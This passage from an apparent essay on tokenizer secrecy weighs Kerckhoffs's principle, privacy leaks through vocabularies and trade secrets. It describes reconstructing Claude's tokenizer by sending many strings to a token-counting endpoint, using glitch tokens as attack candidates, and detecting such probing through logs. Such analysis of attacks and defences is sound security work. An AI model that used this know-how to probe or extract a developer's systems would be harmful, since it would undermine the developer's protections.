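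Similarly, Debenedetti and colleagues distinguish privacy that is inherent in a system from "privacy-through-obscurity", which lasts only while some details remain secret, and they expect such secrecy to be short-lived. The reconstructions of Claude's tokenizer support that expectation. Whether or not developers publish their tokenizer files, they should therefore choose input checks that work against an attacker who has the tokenizer, such as encoding user text with special tokens disabled.

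Kerckhoffs's principle has limits here. It concerns what a defence should depend on, and does not require anyone to publish a design or imply that publishing is harmless. A tokenizer also has no key that could stay secret once the rest was public. Most importantly, a tokenizer is partly a record of its training text. If that text is confidential, the vocabulary may itself need protection, and the principle gives no reason to reveal it.

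### The best case for withholding

The strongest reason to withhold a tokenizer is that its training text was private. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer trained on medical records, whose vocabulary might contain unusual words from patients' files. But withholding the tokenizer would not be enough to protect those words, because anyone who could use a token-counting endpoint could test whether a rare surname was a single token. A hospital would do better to reuse a public tokenizer, or train one on public text, and accept slightly longer token sequences.

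A company also has a reasonable interest in hiding its data mix from competitors. Withholding the tokenizer protects this secret best, because token counts reveal little about the merge order. It may also help the company claim trade secret protection, which many countries grant only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A competitor could still learn a lot about the company's priorities by testing the model in different languages.

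Logging is useful against the first person who tries to reconstruct the tokenizer. *Claude Token Counter* (Willison, 2024) notes that the count endpoint required an API key at launch, even though it was free. Anthropic can therefore connect requests to an account. Few ordinary customers submit hundreds of thousands of short, unrelated strings, so the pattern should be easy to detect, and the company could then slow the account down or ask its owner about the requests. But once someone publishes the results, everyone else can use them offline. Anyone can now download *ctok* and its vocabulary files and reuse them under an open licence, and Anthropic has no record of how they are used.

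Withholding a tokenizer can also give a developer time, perhaps a few months, to find and repair glitch tokens before attackers have a list of candidates, or to announce a product for a new language before competitors notice the change in vocabulary. The developer could publish the tokenizer afterward, so customers and auditors would wait only a few months for the exact files.
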